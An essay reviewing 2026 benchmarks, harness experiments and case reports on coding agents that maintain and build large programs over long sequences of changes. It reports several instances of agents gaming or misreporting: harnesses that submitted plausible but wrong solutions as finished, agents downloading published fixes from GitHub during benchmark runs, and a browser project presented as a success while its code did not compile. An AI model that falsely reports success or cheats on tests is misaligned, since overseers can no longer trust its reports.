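SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench measure whether each change succeeded. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts new features and regressions separately. It divides the history of seven projects, in five languages, into 98 milestones. A milestone changes about 570 lines in 27 files on average, and has about 17 tests that should start to pass and more than 6,200 that should keep passing. The agents worked through each project in one continuous session, unlike those in BOBA-Bench, with compaction when the context filled up.

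For each milestone, recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares repairs with damage:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. An agent that makes all 17 new tests pass and breaks 17 old ones has a recall of 100%, a precision of 18/35, or 51%, and a score of 68%. It loses almost a third of the score for breaking fewer than 0.3% of the existing tests. A penalty this large may be justified, because each broken test could mean a fault that affects a customer, such as a wrong invoice.

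Agents scored over 80% on isolated milestones. In sequence, the best result was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6, and no model completed more than 13.4% of milestones without any failure. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The 80% is high partly because annotators had a strong agent try each milestone on its own and added missing details to the description until it was solvable, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do with an ordinary request. The comparison is still fair, since the milestones and their descriptions are the same in both settings.

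Recall rose almost linearly through a project, while precision levelled off for every model. Agents kept delivering new features at a steady pace as regressions accumulated. For Claude Opus 4.6, Deng and colleagues followed each broken test until it worked again or the project ended, and had another model trace the causes. About 57% of the failures began with a logic error, where the agent worked on the right thing but got it wrong. The rest came from missing parts or unnecessary edits.

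In these runs, agents in the middle of a project needed a median of about 0.83 times as many turns as they did on the same milestones in isolation, apparently because they reused what they already knew about the code. The conversation and its summaries therefore preserved some useful knowledge from one milestone to the next, but not enough to stop the regressions. A better memory might still help, since agents read and searched much more after each compaction, as if to rebuild what they had lost.

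The models in this study are from early 2026 or earlier. Within Claude Code, the score rose from 25.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 36.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores rose more on the newer BOBA-Bench, from 39.2% of chains for Claude Opus 4.8 to 61.6% for Opus 5 and 66.7% for Opus 5.5.

### Code that gets harder to change

The developers of an existing project have already chosen its structure, so an agent that extends it rarely has to deal with the consequences of its own bad design decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents start from scratch. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem, and each checkpoint specifies only the program's external behavior. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that assumed Python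 throughout has to rewrite much of the tool twice, just as the billing program's engineers must now rewrite code that assumed dollars.

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints when all earlier tests were included and 28.1% when only the current checkpoint's tests counted. It passed the core tests, which cover only what the description states explicitly, on 66.8% of checkpoints. The agents could usually implement the behavior described but missed cases they had to infer.

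Orlanski and colleagues also measured the state of the code. Each function f has a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f),

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Structural erosion is the share of all mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose an invoice function has a CC of 9 and 36 lines. Its mass is 54, and none of it counts as eroded. An agent adds three currency checks, which bring it to a CC of 12 and 49 lines. Now its mass is 84, and all of it counts. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

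Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it got worse faster. The comparison is imperfect because most of those projects are mature software with users, while the agents' programs were newly written. Prompts that asked for good quality made the first version cleaner but didn't slow the decline afterwards. They also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1%, while correctness fell by 2.3 points. This is some evidence that instructions in the harness won't be enough, although the researchers tried only a few prompts.

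It is less clear whether erosion causes failures. In SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, but later checkpoints may be harder, and the benchmark has no runs that start from clean code for comparison. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of agents' earlier changes, such as size and complexity, and none predicted when those changes would hinder the next one. But Naur's compiler took ten years to lose its structure, and harm that builds up over dozens of changes would not show up in the study's episodes, which stop after three.

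On SlopCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 passed 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2% of checkpoints, which is essentially no change, while OpenAI's models rose from 9.7% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 14.8% for GPT 5.5. The Claude figures give some support to the view that models need a new training signal to learn design. That support would be stronger if the models released after Opus 4.7, which did much better on BOBA-Bench, did no better on SlopCodeBench.

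### Larger changes in one session

None of the sequences so far reaches the size of the engineering-complexity milestone in a single project of known difficulty. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer in number of lines, but its tasks are not chained together. Each of the 115 tasks gives the agent one release of an open-source project and a single two-hour session to implement the next release. The developers changed a median of 3,700 lines in 51 files, and the largest change was over 30,000 lines. The tasks have a median of five targets, each with its own tests.

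Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 13 models, completed 39.1% of the tasks. Its average completion score, which gives partial credit for each target, was 69.2%. If five targets each succeeded independently at that rate, all five would succeed about 16% of the time, so successes here also cluster within tasks.

Success fell steadily as tasks grew larger. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48% of the tasks with the fewest changed files, 19% of those with the most, and 15% of those with seven or more targets. Above 10,000 changed lines, even the strongest models had little success. Claude Opus 4.6, the next strongest model after Opus 4.7, usually wrote complete code that built without errors, and in 58% of its failures the code behaved wrongly.

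The two-hour limit makes these figures hard to interpret. One task covers an upgrade of Optuna, a library for tuning machine-learning models, that took its developers 164 days. Most models gained little after their first 200 actions, which suggests they were stuck rather than short of time. But Claude Opus 4.7 was still improving at the limit. Each model had only one attempt per task, and the tests don't measure how easy the resulting code would be to maintain.

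### Small programs and missing human scores

The six benchmarks differ most in the size of the changes and in whether they include a run from correct code.

| Benchmark | Sequence | Size of a change | Comparison run from correct code | Strongest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE | 5 to 15 steps | up to about 42,000 lines in a first step | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-Maintain | 3 changes | median 17 lines | Yes | GPT-5.6-Luna |
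| BOBA-Bench | 20 requests | about 410 lines | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-Milestone | 9 to 23 milestones | about 570 lines | Yes | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SlopCodeBench | 3 to 8 checkpoints | not stated | No | GPT 5.5 |
| RoadmapBench | one session, about 5 targets | median 3,700 lines | No | Claude Opus 4.7 |

The clearest evidence about causes comes from the smallest programs. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, or about 17,000 tokens, so an agent can read all of it. The largest has 128,632 lines, about a quarter as many as the billing program. The finding that agents do as well on their own working code may not hold for a program in which they can overlook the nightly report, because they would also have to find every place that an earlier change affected. Multi-step SWE has the most demanding tasks, but its results can't show how much of the failure comes from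 inherited faults.

Most of these benchmarks use public projects, so models may have seen the later versions in training. Zeng and colleagues checked this for one library and found that a median of 9% of the agents' lines matched the original project, many of them probably by chance. Remembering the later versions would raise agents' scores, so it can't explain why they are low. In SWE-Maintain, it could have given the developers' code an advantage, but Pan and colleagues found none where the agent's code passed all earlier tests.

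None of the six papers' main results includes scores for people who worked through the same sequences under the same conditions. In SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench, the developers' own changes pass the tests, but only changes that pass were included, and the same developers wrote many of the tests. SlopCodeBench uses human projects to compare code quality, not success. RoadmapBench's appendix on human evaluation describes the doctoral students who built and reviewed the tasks.

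Few people could write a PHP interpreter in the few hours that Multi-step SWE allows for a step, so an 18.5% solve rate doesn't show that agents are worse than engineers given the same time. With enough time, people do take real projects through such sequences, though they also ship regressions and fix them after users complain. The most useful human score would come from engineers who are new to a project and can't see the hidden tests. If they too left faults unnoticed in one request out of twenty, the main difference between agents and people would be what happens afterwards, when colleagues, customers and the engineers themselves find and fix the faults.

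## Experiments that alter the agent's software, memory or weights

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, so a low score doesn't show which one is responsible. Researchers can find out by changing one part of an agent and keeping the rest the same. If an agent starts to finish long series of changes after a company replaces only the harness, it didn't need a new machine-learning method to do so. A failure to improve is weaker evidence, because a different harness might have helped. The experiments below begin with changes to software that anyone can edit and end with changes to the weights after release, which advocates of continual learning consider necessary.

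### One model in several harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode give the model separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, send it long instructions and compact the history automatically. mini-SWE-agent gives it only a command line, and stops when the history no longer fits in the context window. Agents' results vary from run to run, so Liu and Han also repeated many runs with nothing changed. The table shows how many of 45 SWE-bench Verified problems four of the models passed. Each problem would take a person an hour or more, and each number comes from one run.

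| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

In the median case, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of these problems, the same share as running the same harness again. Swapping the model had a much larger effect. Qwen3.6-35B passed 10 to 15 problems depending on the harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38. On 447 easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models, although Claude Code sends the most text with every step and mini-SWE-agent the least.

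There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier problems, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that the output limit has cut off. But it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems. Other benchmarks show larger gaps. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the 77 everyday digital tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026) when it ran in Codex, and 13.0% in Qwen Code. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding in repositories, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in the Cline harness, while two other models scored 10 to 14 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode.

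Such gaps often reflect a poor fit between a model and a harness. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A bad harness can therefore greatly lower a good model's score, but once a harness works properly, extra engineering seems to add little to the solve rate on tasks of this kind.

The harness can still change how many tokens an agent uses and how it fails. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The solve rates differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest. OpenHands submitted 6 plausible but wrong solutions with one model and 8 with the other, while Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. An engineer who gives an agent the currency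 change would much rather hear that the agent is stuck than receive a wrong change marked as finished. However, 14 cases are too few to show that a harness can reliably prevent false reports of success.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked five open-source harnesses and found that four had 10 to 18 releases a week, compared with fewer than one for the code editor VS Code. To see whether new releases get better results, they connected 35 successive versions of Qwen Code to the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and ran each version twice on the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

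The solve rate averaged 30.5% and had no significant trend. Average tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine versions to about 668,000 in the latest. Newer versions sent longer instructions and took 18% more turns. These two increases multiplied because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn.

The versions scored between 23% and 39%, but part of this spread is chance. Two runs of the same version agreed on 87.7% of tasks. At that rate of agreement, the scores of 35 identical versions would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the best and worst would differ by about 10 points. The actual difference was 16 points, which suggests that some versions really were better than others. One of the earliest versions had the highest score.

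Version 0.1.5 used 52% more tokens than the version released a day earlier, with no gain in solve rate. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and the way the harness presents tool output to the model. The changes passed all the project's automated tests, because none of them measured how well the agent worked.

### What these comparisons leave out

All of the comparisons on SWE-bench Verified use single repairs, most of which take few steps, so the harness has little history to manage and no earlier work to protect. The benchmark also has the faults that led OpenAI to abandon it. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 458 of the 492 problems that Liu and Han could run. If OpenAI's auditors were right about the broken tests, at least 40 of those passes came from seriously flawed problems. The model may also have solved some problems by remembering the published fix, and a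 better harness can't improve a remembered answer. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the original fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han blocked access and discarded those runs.

The harnesses are also alike in that the model chooses which tests to run and when to stop. A harness that accepted a change only after every earlier test passed would differ more from Claude Code than OpenCode does. The failure messages in BOBA-Bench were a step toward such a harness, and they raised the score more than most of the harness swaps above, although they depended on hidden tests.

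### Teams of agents

A harness can also run several agents on one job. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, using a harness with a lead agent and, in most runs, up to five workers. The lead receives the task and starts each worker by writing it an assignment. A worker starts with only that assignment in its context window, but all the agents share the same files. When a worker finishes, the harness passes its last message to the lead, which can give it more work or start another worker.

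The tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent gets a program's documentation and can run the program but can't read its code. It has to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 original programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Hidden tests score the result from 0 to 1, with partial credit. In the table, Sol is a strong version of GPT-5.6 and Luna is a cheap one. Sol is always the lead agent. Every team has instructions to plan, implement and verify in turn, and its lead keeps working while the workers run.

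| Arrangement | Mean score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, short prompt | 0.52 | $0.24 |
| One agent, prompt with the three stages | 0.58 | $0.38 |
| Team, Luna workers write code | 0.56 | $0.45 |
| Team, Luna workers plan | 0.60 | $0.50 |
| Team, Sol workers plan | 0.64 | $1.24 |
| Team, Sol workers help at every stage | 0.63 | $2.55 |

The longer prompt alone added 5.6 points for 14 cents. Sol planners added another 5.9 points for 86 cents. Having workers also write and check code doubled the cost again without raising the score. Cheap workers were useful for gathering information, but when they wrote code, the team did worse than a single Sol agent with the same prompt.

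Planning helped most because the agents had to discover what the original program did. Each planner ran it about seven times, so adding planners gave the lead more information, and the score rose by 2.2 points between two planners and sixteen. Adding coders or checkers beyond four brought no further gain. One likely reason is that the lead's final check did not grow with the team. The lead ran the original program five or six times after the last report, whether it was combining work from two coders or sixteen.

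Letting agents message each other did not help either. When Samway and colleagues gave every agent a messaging tool, Sol teams' scores didn't change and Luna teams' scores fell by about 4 to 7 points. In Sol teams, 84% of the messages went to the lead, which would soon have received the same results anyway.

Part of the teams' advantage may come simply from doing more work. The single agent with the longer prompt stopped after an average of 2.5 minutes and 22 tool calls, on tasks that include rewriting a PHP interpreter. Samway and colleagues did not give a single agent the same budget as a team, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from coordination and how much from extra computing. The gains were also generally smaller on harder tasks, and some models gained nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 teams, for example, cost about twice as much as one agent and scored no higher.

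In the billing program, planners could each read a different part of the code and list everything that assumes dollars. That resembles the discovery work that teams did well on ProgramBench, and the lead could still write all the changes itself. But ProgramBench agents can compare their work with the original program at any time. The billing team has no program that handles yen to compare with, and adding planners wouldn't supply one. The projects with far larger teams of agents, described in the next section, have mostly had something similar to compare with.

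### Keeping a long history within the window

An agent that works for days on the currency change will fill its context window many times. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could change how the agent handles this while everything else stayed fixed. They compared five strategies at four window sizes, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, with four models on two benchmarks. Their most complete strategy works as follows after each step of the agent:

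1. The harness adds the model's latest reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output to the history.
2. It marks the instructions and the most recent steps as protected. Everything between them is the middle.
3. If the history is longer than a first threshold, the harness moves the bulky tool outputs in the middle to a file and leaves a short stub in place of each one. The model can retrieve an original by its number.
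4. If the history is still longer than a second, higher threshold, a separate call to the same model summarises the oldest part of the middle.

Suppose the thresholds are 80,000 and 110,000 tokens, and the agent's history has reached 84,000. The instructions and recent steps take up 24,000 tokens, and the middle takes up the other 60,000. Of those, 50,000 are file contents and test results, which the harness replaces with 2,000 tokens of stubs, shrinking the history to 36,000. The code of the nightly report is gone, but the model's remark that the report also needs changing is still there, because the harness removes only tool output at this stage. The remark could be lost only when the model writes a summary, which this strategy delays as long as possible.

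Managing the history helped most when the context window was small. Nearly all the benefit came from preventing overflow, which ends the attempt. Agents with a managed history kept going for longer but otherwise behaved much the same. Removing tool output before summarising was the most efficient strategy. Giving the models a way to retrieve the originals did not improve accuracy, and they rarely used it, perhaps because they could reopen the file.

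These results suggest that compaction keeps an agent working but doesn't make it better at the work. They come from three sizes of Nemotron-3 and Mistral Medium 3.5, all well below the best current models, and from tasks that end with one result. Even a million-token window is small for a month-long project, so managing it should help a lot. But such a project also has more decisions that a summary could lose, and neither benchmark includes later changes that depend on a forgotten decision. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to context-management code were among those most often associated with worse results, so mistakes there can do harm even on short tasks.

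Fan and colleagues also varied the planning and file-editing tools. A tool for keeping a written plan raised the success of weaker models because they worked long enough to attempt an edit. For stronger models, it mainly saved money. Ready-made file-editing tools helped models that were bad at using the command line, while the other models did as well without them, at lower cost. Stronger models need less help from the harness, at least on tasks of this length.

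A larger context window doesn't remove the problem if accuracy falls as the window fills. Researchers usually test for this by hiding facts in longer and longer texts and asking about them. A programming version would give an agent the same bug and the same relevant files each time, but add more unrelated code from the program until the window was nearly full. Any additional failures would then come from the extra text. Fan and colleagues didn't measure this, because they changed the size of the window and not the amount of irrelevant material in it.

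### Giving the agent the right files

*AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* reports a small test by a software engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 21 past bug fixes in Jenkins, an automation server with about 2 million lines of code, four times as many as the billing program. It fixed 12 when given only the description from the bug tracker and 13 when given a full description that named the files to change. If finding the relevant code were an agent's main difficulty in a large program, telling it where to look should have solved most of the problem.

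One of the failures involved a bug that let users delete a build that was still running. The agent added a check to the command that deletes builds, whereas the developers had put theirs in the shared function that every deletion goes through. The agent's version fixed the reported symptom, but users could still delete running builds in other ways.

Claude Opus 4.7, given only the bug descriptions, fixed 13 of the 21 bugs and failed on the same eight that Sonnet had failed on with the full description. The engineer concluded that neither better models nor better search would remove such failures, and that teams would have to write down how their systems work, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It covers 21 bugs in one program, apparently with one attempt for each prompt, so a difference of one bug could be chance. It also didn't test whether documentation would help, which could be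 done by running the same bugs again with a good guide to Jenkins in the prompt. If the guide prevented the failures, the models would have been missing text, which a harness can supply.

The nightly report, by contrast, is easy to fix once the agent has found it. To find it, the agent could have 50 copies of the model read 100,000 tokens each, which would cover all 5 million tokens of the billing program. At the prices that Samway and colleagues list, reading the program once would cost about $1 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $20 with Sol. Each copy would look for code that depends on every amount being in dollars, and one of them would read the report even if it didn't contain the word "invoice".

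A recursive language model is a more flexible version of this. The harness stores the long input as data in a programming environment and gives the model only a description of the data and its size. The model writes code that searches the data, splits it into pieces, calls a copy of the model on each piece and collects the answers. The model can use those answers to write a narrower query. The whole program never has to fit in one context window, and the weights stay the same, so this is also extension.

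Copies of a model can read every file in a program and still miss relevant ones. If a copy recognises a relevant file 95% of the time and there are forty such files, all forty are found about 13% of the time. Three independent readings would raise this to more than 99%, but copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. Some dependencies also can't be seen from a single piece of the program. For example, a function may add up numbers without any sign that they are money. The agent could follow these dependencies by tracing calls between pieces, but that takes more steps and it could again miss one.

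### Notes that last beyond a task

So far the agent has started each job with nothing from earlier jobs. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, survey systems that carry something over. They describe an agent at stage t as

A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t),

where S is its stored material (memories, skills, tools and context), H is the structure of the harness and of any team, and θ is the weights. After a task, the system may propose a new version of any of the three, based on what happened. It then either accepts the proposal, which makes it part of A_{t+1}, or keeps the old agent.

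This definition excludes most of what agents do. Fixing the nightly report changes the billing program but leaves the agent as it was. If the agent saves a note that several reports add up payments without calling the invoice code, the note counts only if the agent uses it in later work and that work goes better as a result. A note can also make later work worse. After adding a currency field to the functions that handle payments, an agent might record that every function with a total needs a currency field, and later add one to a function that counts customers.

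Changes to an agent's stored material are the easiest to inspect and undo. Changes to its harness affect more decisions, and changes to its weights can affect all of them, but developers find both harder to trace to a cause or reverse. Zhou and colleagues found that current products favour stored material and editable harnesses, and that researchers still mostly evaluate agents by their results on individual tasks. Those results can't show that an agent has learned, because any gain would appear on the next task.

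Measuring the effect of an agent's notes requires two copies of the agent with the same model, budget and tasks, one that keeps its notes between tasks and one that starts afresh each time. A third copy could receive equally long notes about an unrelated program, to test whether extra text helps regardless of its content. The comparison needs many tasks because agents' results vary so much between runs. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Detecting a gain half that size would take about 1,800. Because a note from the first task can affect all the others, researchers would also have to repeat whole sequences instead of single tasks, and a project with 20 changes would count as little more than one observation.

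### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training lets a model learn from the material in front of it by adjusting its weights. In the simplest form, the harness takes a text x, such as some of the billing program's code, and measures how badly the model predicts each next token. This error is L(θ; x). Each training step then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

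θ′ = θ − η ∇θ L(θ; x),

where η sets the size of the step. This is the same kind of update that developers use in pre-training, but it happens after release and on one customer's material. After enough steps, the model could use the program's private terms, such as "settlement window", without having their definitions in the prompt. That would address Byrnes's argument that some concepts take too many layers of explanation to learn from context. It would also free the agent from the limit of the window, since 5 million tokens of code can pass through training in small pieces.

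Training a model on a program's code would not add facts that the code lacks. A model trained on a billing program, for example, still wouldn't know about an auditor's rule for refunds unless somebody had written it down or the model learned it from an engineer's correction. For the model to learn from corrections or failed tests, the developer has to replace the prediction error with a reward, as in reinforcement learning. Agent-RLVR and SWE-RL, two methods in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, change the weights in response to feedback from coding. Agent-RLVR can combine attempts from many tasks before an update, which is closer to ordinary training than to an engineer learning from a mistake by the next day.

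The main difficulty is forgetting. The same weights hold everything the model knows, and a step that improves its grasp of the billing program pays no attention to the rest. For a small step, the error on some older skill changes to approximately

L_old(θ′) ≈ L_old(θ) − η ∇L_old · ∇L_new,

where L_new is the error on the new material. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the model improves at both. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the older skill gets worse. With thousands of steps on one program, even a slight conflict can add up. A model might learn that amounts are always whole cents, because they are in this program, and then mishandle currencies that have no cents.

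Developers can limit the damage by mixing examples of older skills into the new training, or by penalising large changes to the original weights. They can also freeze the original weights and train only a small addition. If W is a table of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the model can use W + AB instead, where A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows. The addition then contains 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W. Removing it restores the original model exactly, but also discards everything useful the model learned from the program. Correcting one thing the model learned wrongly is therefore much harder than deleting one bad note from the agent's memory.

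Extra training on code can produce narrow results. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on the recorded work of agents in one harness. When those models attempted the same task in another harness, their scores fell by as much as 29 points, while the scores of models without the extra training varied far less. A model that spent a month learning the billing program could similarly become worse at working on a program that the company acquired the following year. But the study tested adaptation to a harness, not to a codebase, so it demonstrates the risk but doesn't show how common the problem would be.

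Weight updates would matter to the larger disagreement only if they worked better than notes. To test this, two copies of an agent could spend a month on the same program, both writing notes but only one updating its weights, and then attempt the same later changes with the same budget. If the copy that updated its weights caused fewer regressions, the case for a new method would be much stronger. If the two did equally well, a harness could supply the experience that the model lacks, and the fixed weights of current models would be less of a handicap than Patel and Byrnes think.

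### Is the harness a symbolic component?

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the idea that more computing power will lead to human-level AI, draws a different conclusion from the success of coding agents. In a 2026 stage interview, summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that language models are fundamentally limited unless developers combine them with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, as a compiler does. He also argued that the big AI companies have quietly adopted such methods, for instance in Claude Code, while publicly maintaining that scaling is enough.

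He is largely right on the facts. The test runner, the file search, the command line and the rule that removes tool output when a history passes 80,000 tokens are all symbolic. Even mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the harnesses above, gives the model access to all the programs on the machine. Every coding agent combines a language model with other software, without which the model could not run a test.

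This refutes the claim that a network will maintain the billing program with no conventional software around it, but it doesn't show that a new machine-learning method is necessary. Compilers and test runners are decades old, and adding them to a harness doesn't change the model's training. A tool that traced every amount of money through the billing program would be symbolic in Marcus's sense, but it would also be an extension of current methods.

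The experiments suggest that a company would gain more from a better model than from a better harness, which is the opposite of what we should expect if explicit rules accounted for most of the recent progress. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, the scores of one model in five harnesses spanned 4.9 points, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8. Marcus could reply that every harness in these comparisons lets the model run ordinary programs, and that this shared ability is the essential symbolic part. The experiments can't rule that out, since none of them removed the command line. But if he is right, every agent already has the essential part, and improving it further would not close the remaining gap.

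Marcus also makes the stronger prediction that human-level AI will need breakthroughs in several areas, including how systems build models of the world and derive structured representations from raw data. He thinks these will take at least a decade. Deriving structure is close to what Naur meant by having the theory of a program, and the agent that put its check in the wrong part of Jenkins seems to have lacked something like it. A component that read 2 million lines and reliably worked out which rules every part must obey would be a large advance. If developers could build it from existing program-analysis tools and a current model, it would be part of the harness. If the model first had to learn from a signal that no verifier now provides, the component would be a good example of the new method Marcus thinks is missing.

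## Case reports of very large projects done by agents

Researchers keep controlled experiments small because they have to repeat them many times. The largest programs that agents have built or changed come from one-off projects, mostly at companies that sell coding agents. A single project can show that something is possible, but not how often it would work. To judge from a project whether a new method is needed, we have to know whether the agents had an exact reference to check their work against, how much a person directed them, and whether anyone modified the program afterwards.

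### A C compiler from scratch

Carlini, who works at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler there in early 2026. The compiler could build the Linux kernel. His harness was a loop that started a new session whenever an agent's last one ended. There was no lead agent. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and merged its result with the others' work.

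In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust for just under $20,000. It builds Linux for three kinds of processor, along with large programs such as FFmpeg and SQLite, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still can't replace an established compiler. The programs it produces are less efficient than those that GCC, the standard free compiler, produces with all optimisations switched off. It also relies on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux on a PC, because its own output for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

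GCC was also the agents' reference. While they had hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could take a different one. But building the kernel is a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test:

1. It compiles most of the kernel's files, picked at random, with GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in the agents' share of the files.
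3. If the kernel fails, the test moves some of those files over to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the faulty ones.

Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files. The test works only because a compiler that already handles every file correctly exists.

Carlini specified some aspects of the design and left the details to the agents. He put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He wrote that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

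The agents built a compiler of 100,000 lines to a known standard, but near the end of the project they often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini then set up automatic testing of every change and stricter rules for accepting it, but he doesn't report how much this helped. He also tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations and only partly succeeded, and he judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

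Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed. He concluded that agents automate implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Carlini had given the same project to each model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. About two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could. Opus 4.6 did not learn during the project, since every session started afresh and relied on notes in the project's files.

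### A web browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had agents build a web browser called FastRender. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that they ran for close to a week and wrote over 1 million lines. In his first harness, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because most were waiting for access to the file. A version without the waiting also failed, because the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin got better results when some agents only planned, others only carried out tasks, and another judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

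Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the peak. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. The agents had the published web standards, reference images to compare with their own screenshots, and the Rust compiler's error messages. These show whether a page looks right, but they are a looser check than GCC was for the C compiler.

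Fortune (2026) described the project as one of the first in which an AI system had done complex, open-ended software work for a week without human guidance. A developer known as embedding-shape then inspected the code. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (emsh.cat, 2026) reports that automatic checks were failing and that none of about 100 recent commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. In an online discussion, embedding-shape added that someone had spent two hours fixing errors to get the browser to build. Some pages reportedly took a minute to load.

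Lin told Willison that he had deliberately tolerated small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have made the agents wait for one another. He said that the agents usually fixed an error within a few commits and that the error rate was stable. Agents were making thousands of commits an hour at the peak, so the last 100 would cover only a few minutes if they came at that rate. They are weak evidence about the rest of the week, but they show that Cursor had not published a version that other people could build without extra work.

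A week after that inspection, Lin showed Willison the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow, and the agents had disabled their unfinished JavaScript engine. Lin had wanted a browser built from scratch, but the agents used an existing library for page layout, which he blamed on his own instructions. He never intended the browser for real use.

Embedding-shape also built a browser for comparison, using one agent for three days. According to Willison (2026), it has 20,000 lines and displays pages without any outside Rust libraries, while FastRender has about 1.6 million lines. The two programs don't do the same things, but an eighty-fold difference in size makes line count a poor measure of what agents have achieved.

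Lin's post also mentions a project closer to the currency change. Agents replaced Solid, the framework behind the Cursor editor's interface, with another called React, inside the existing program. The work took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000, more than ten times the size of a change in the engineering-complexity milestone. When Lin wrote about it, the result was passing Cursor's tests but still needed careful review.

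### The port of Bun

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, using Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that many of Bun's crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it or released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects most such code. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew it well would need about a year to rewrite it by hand.

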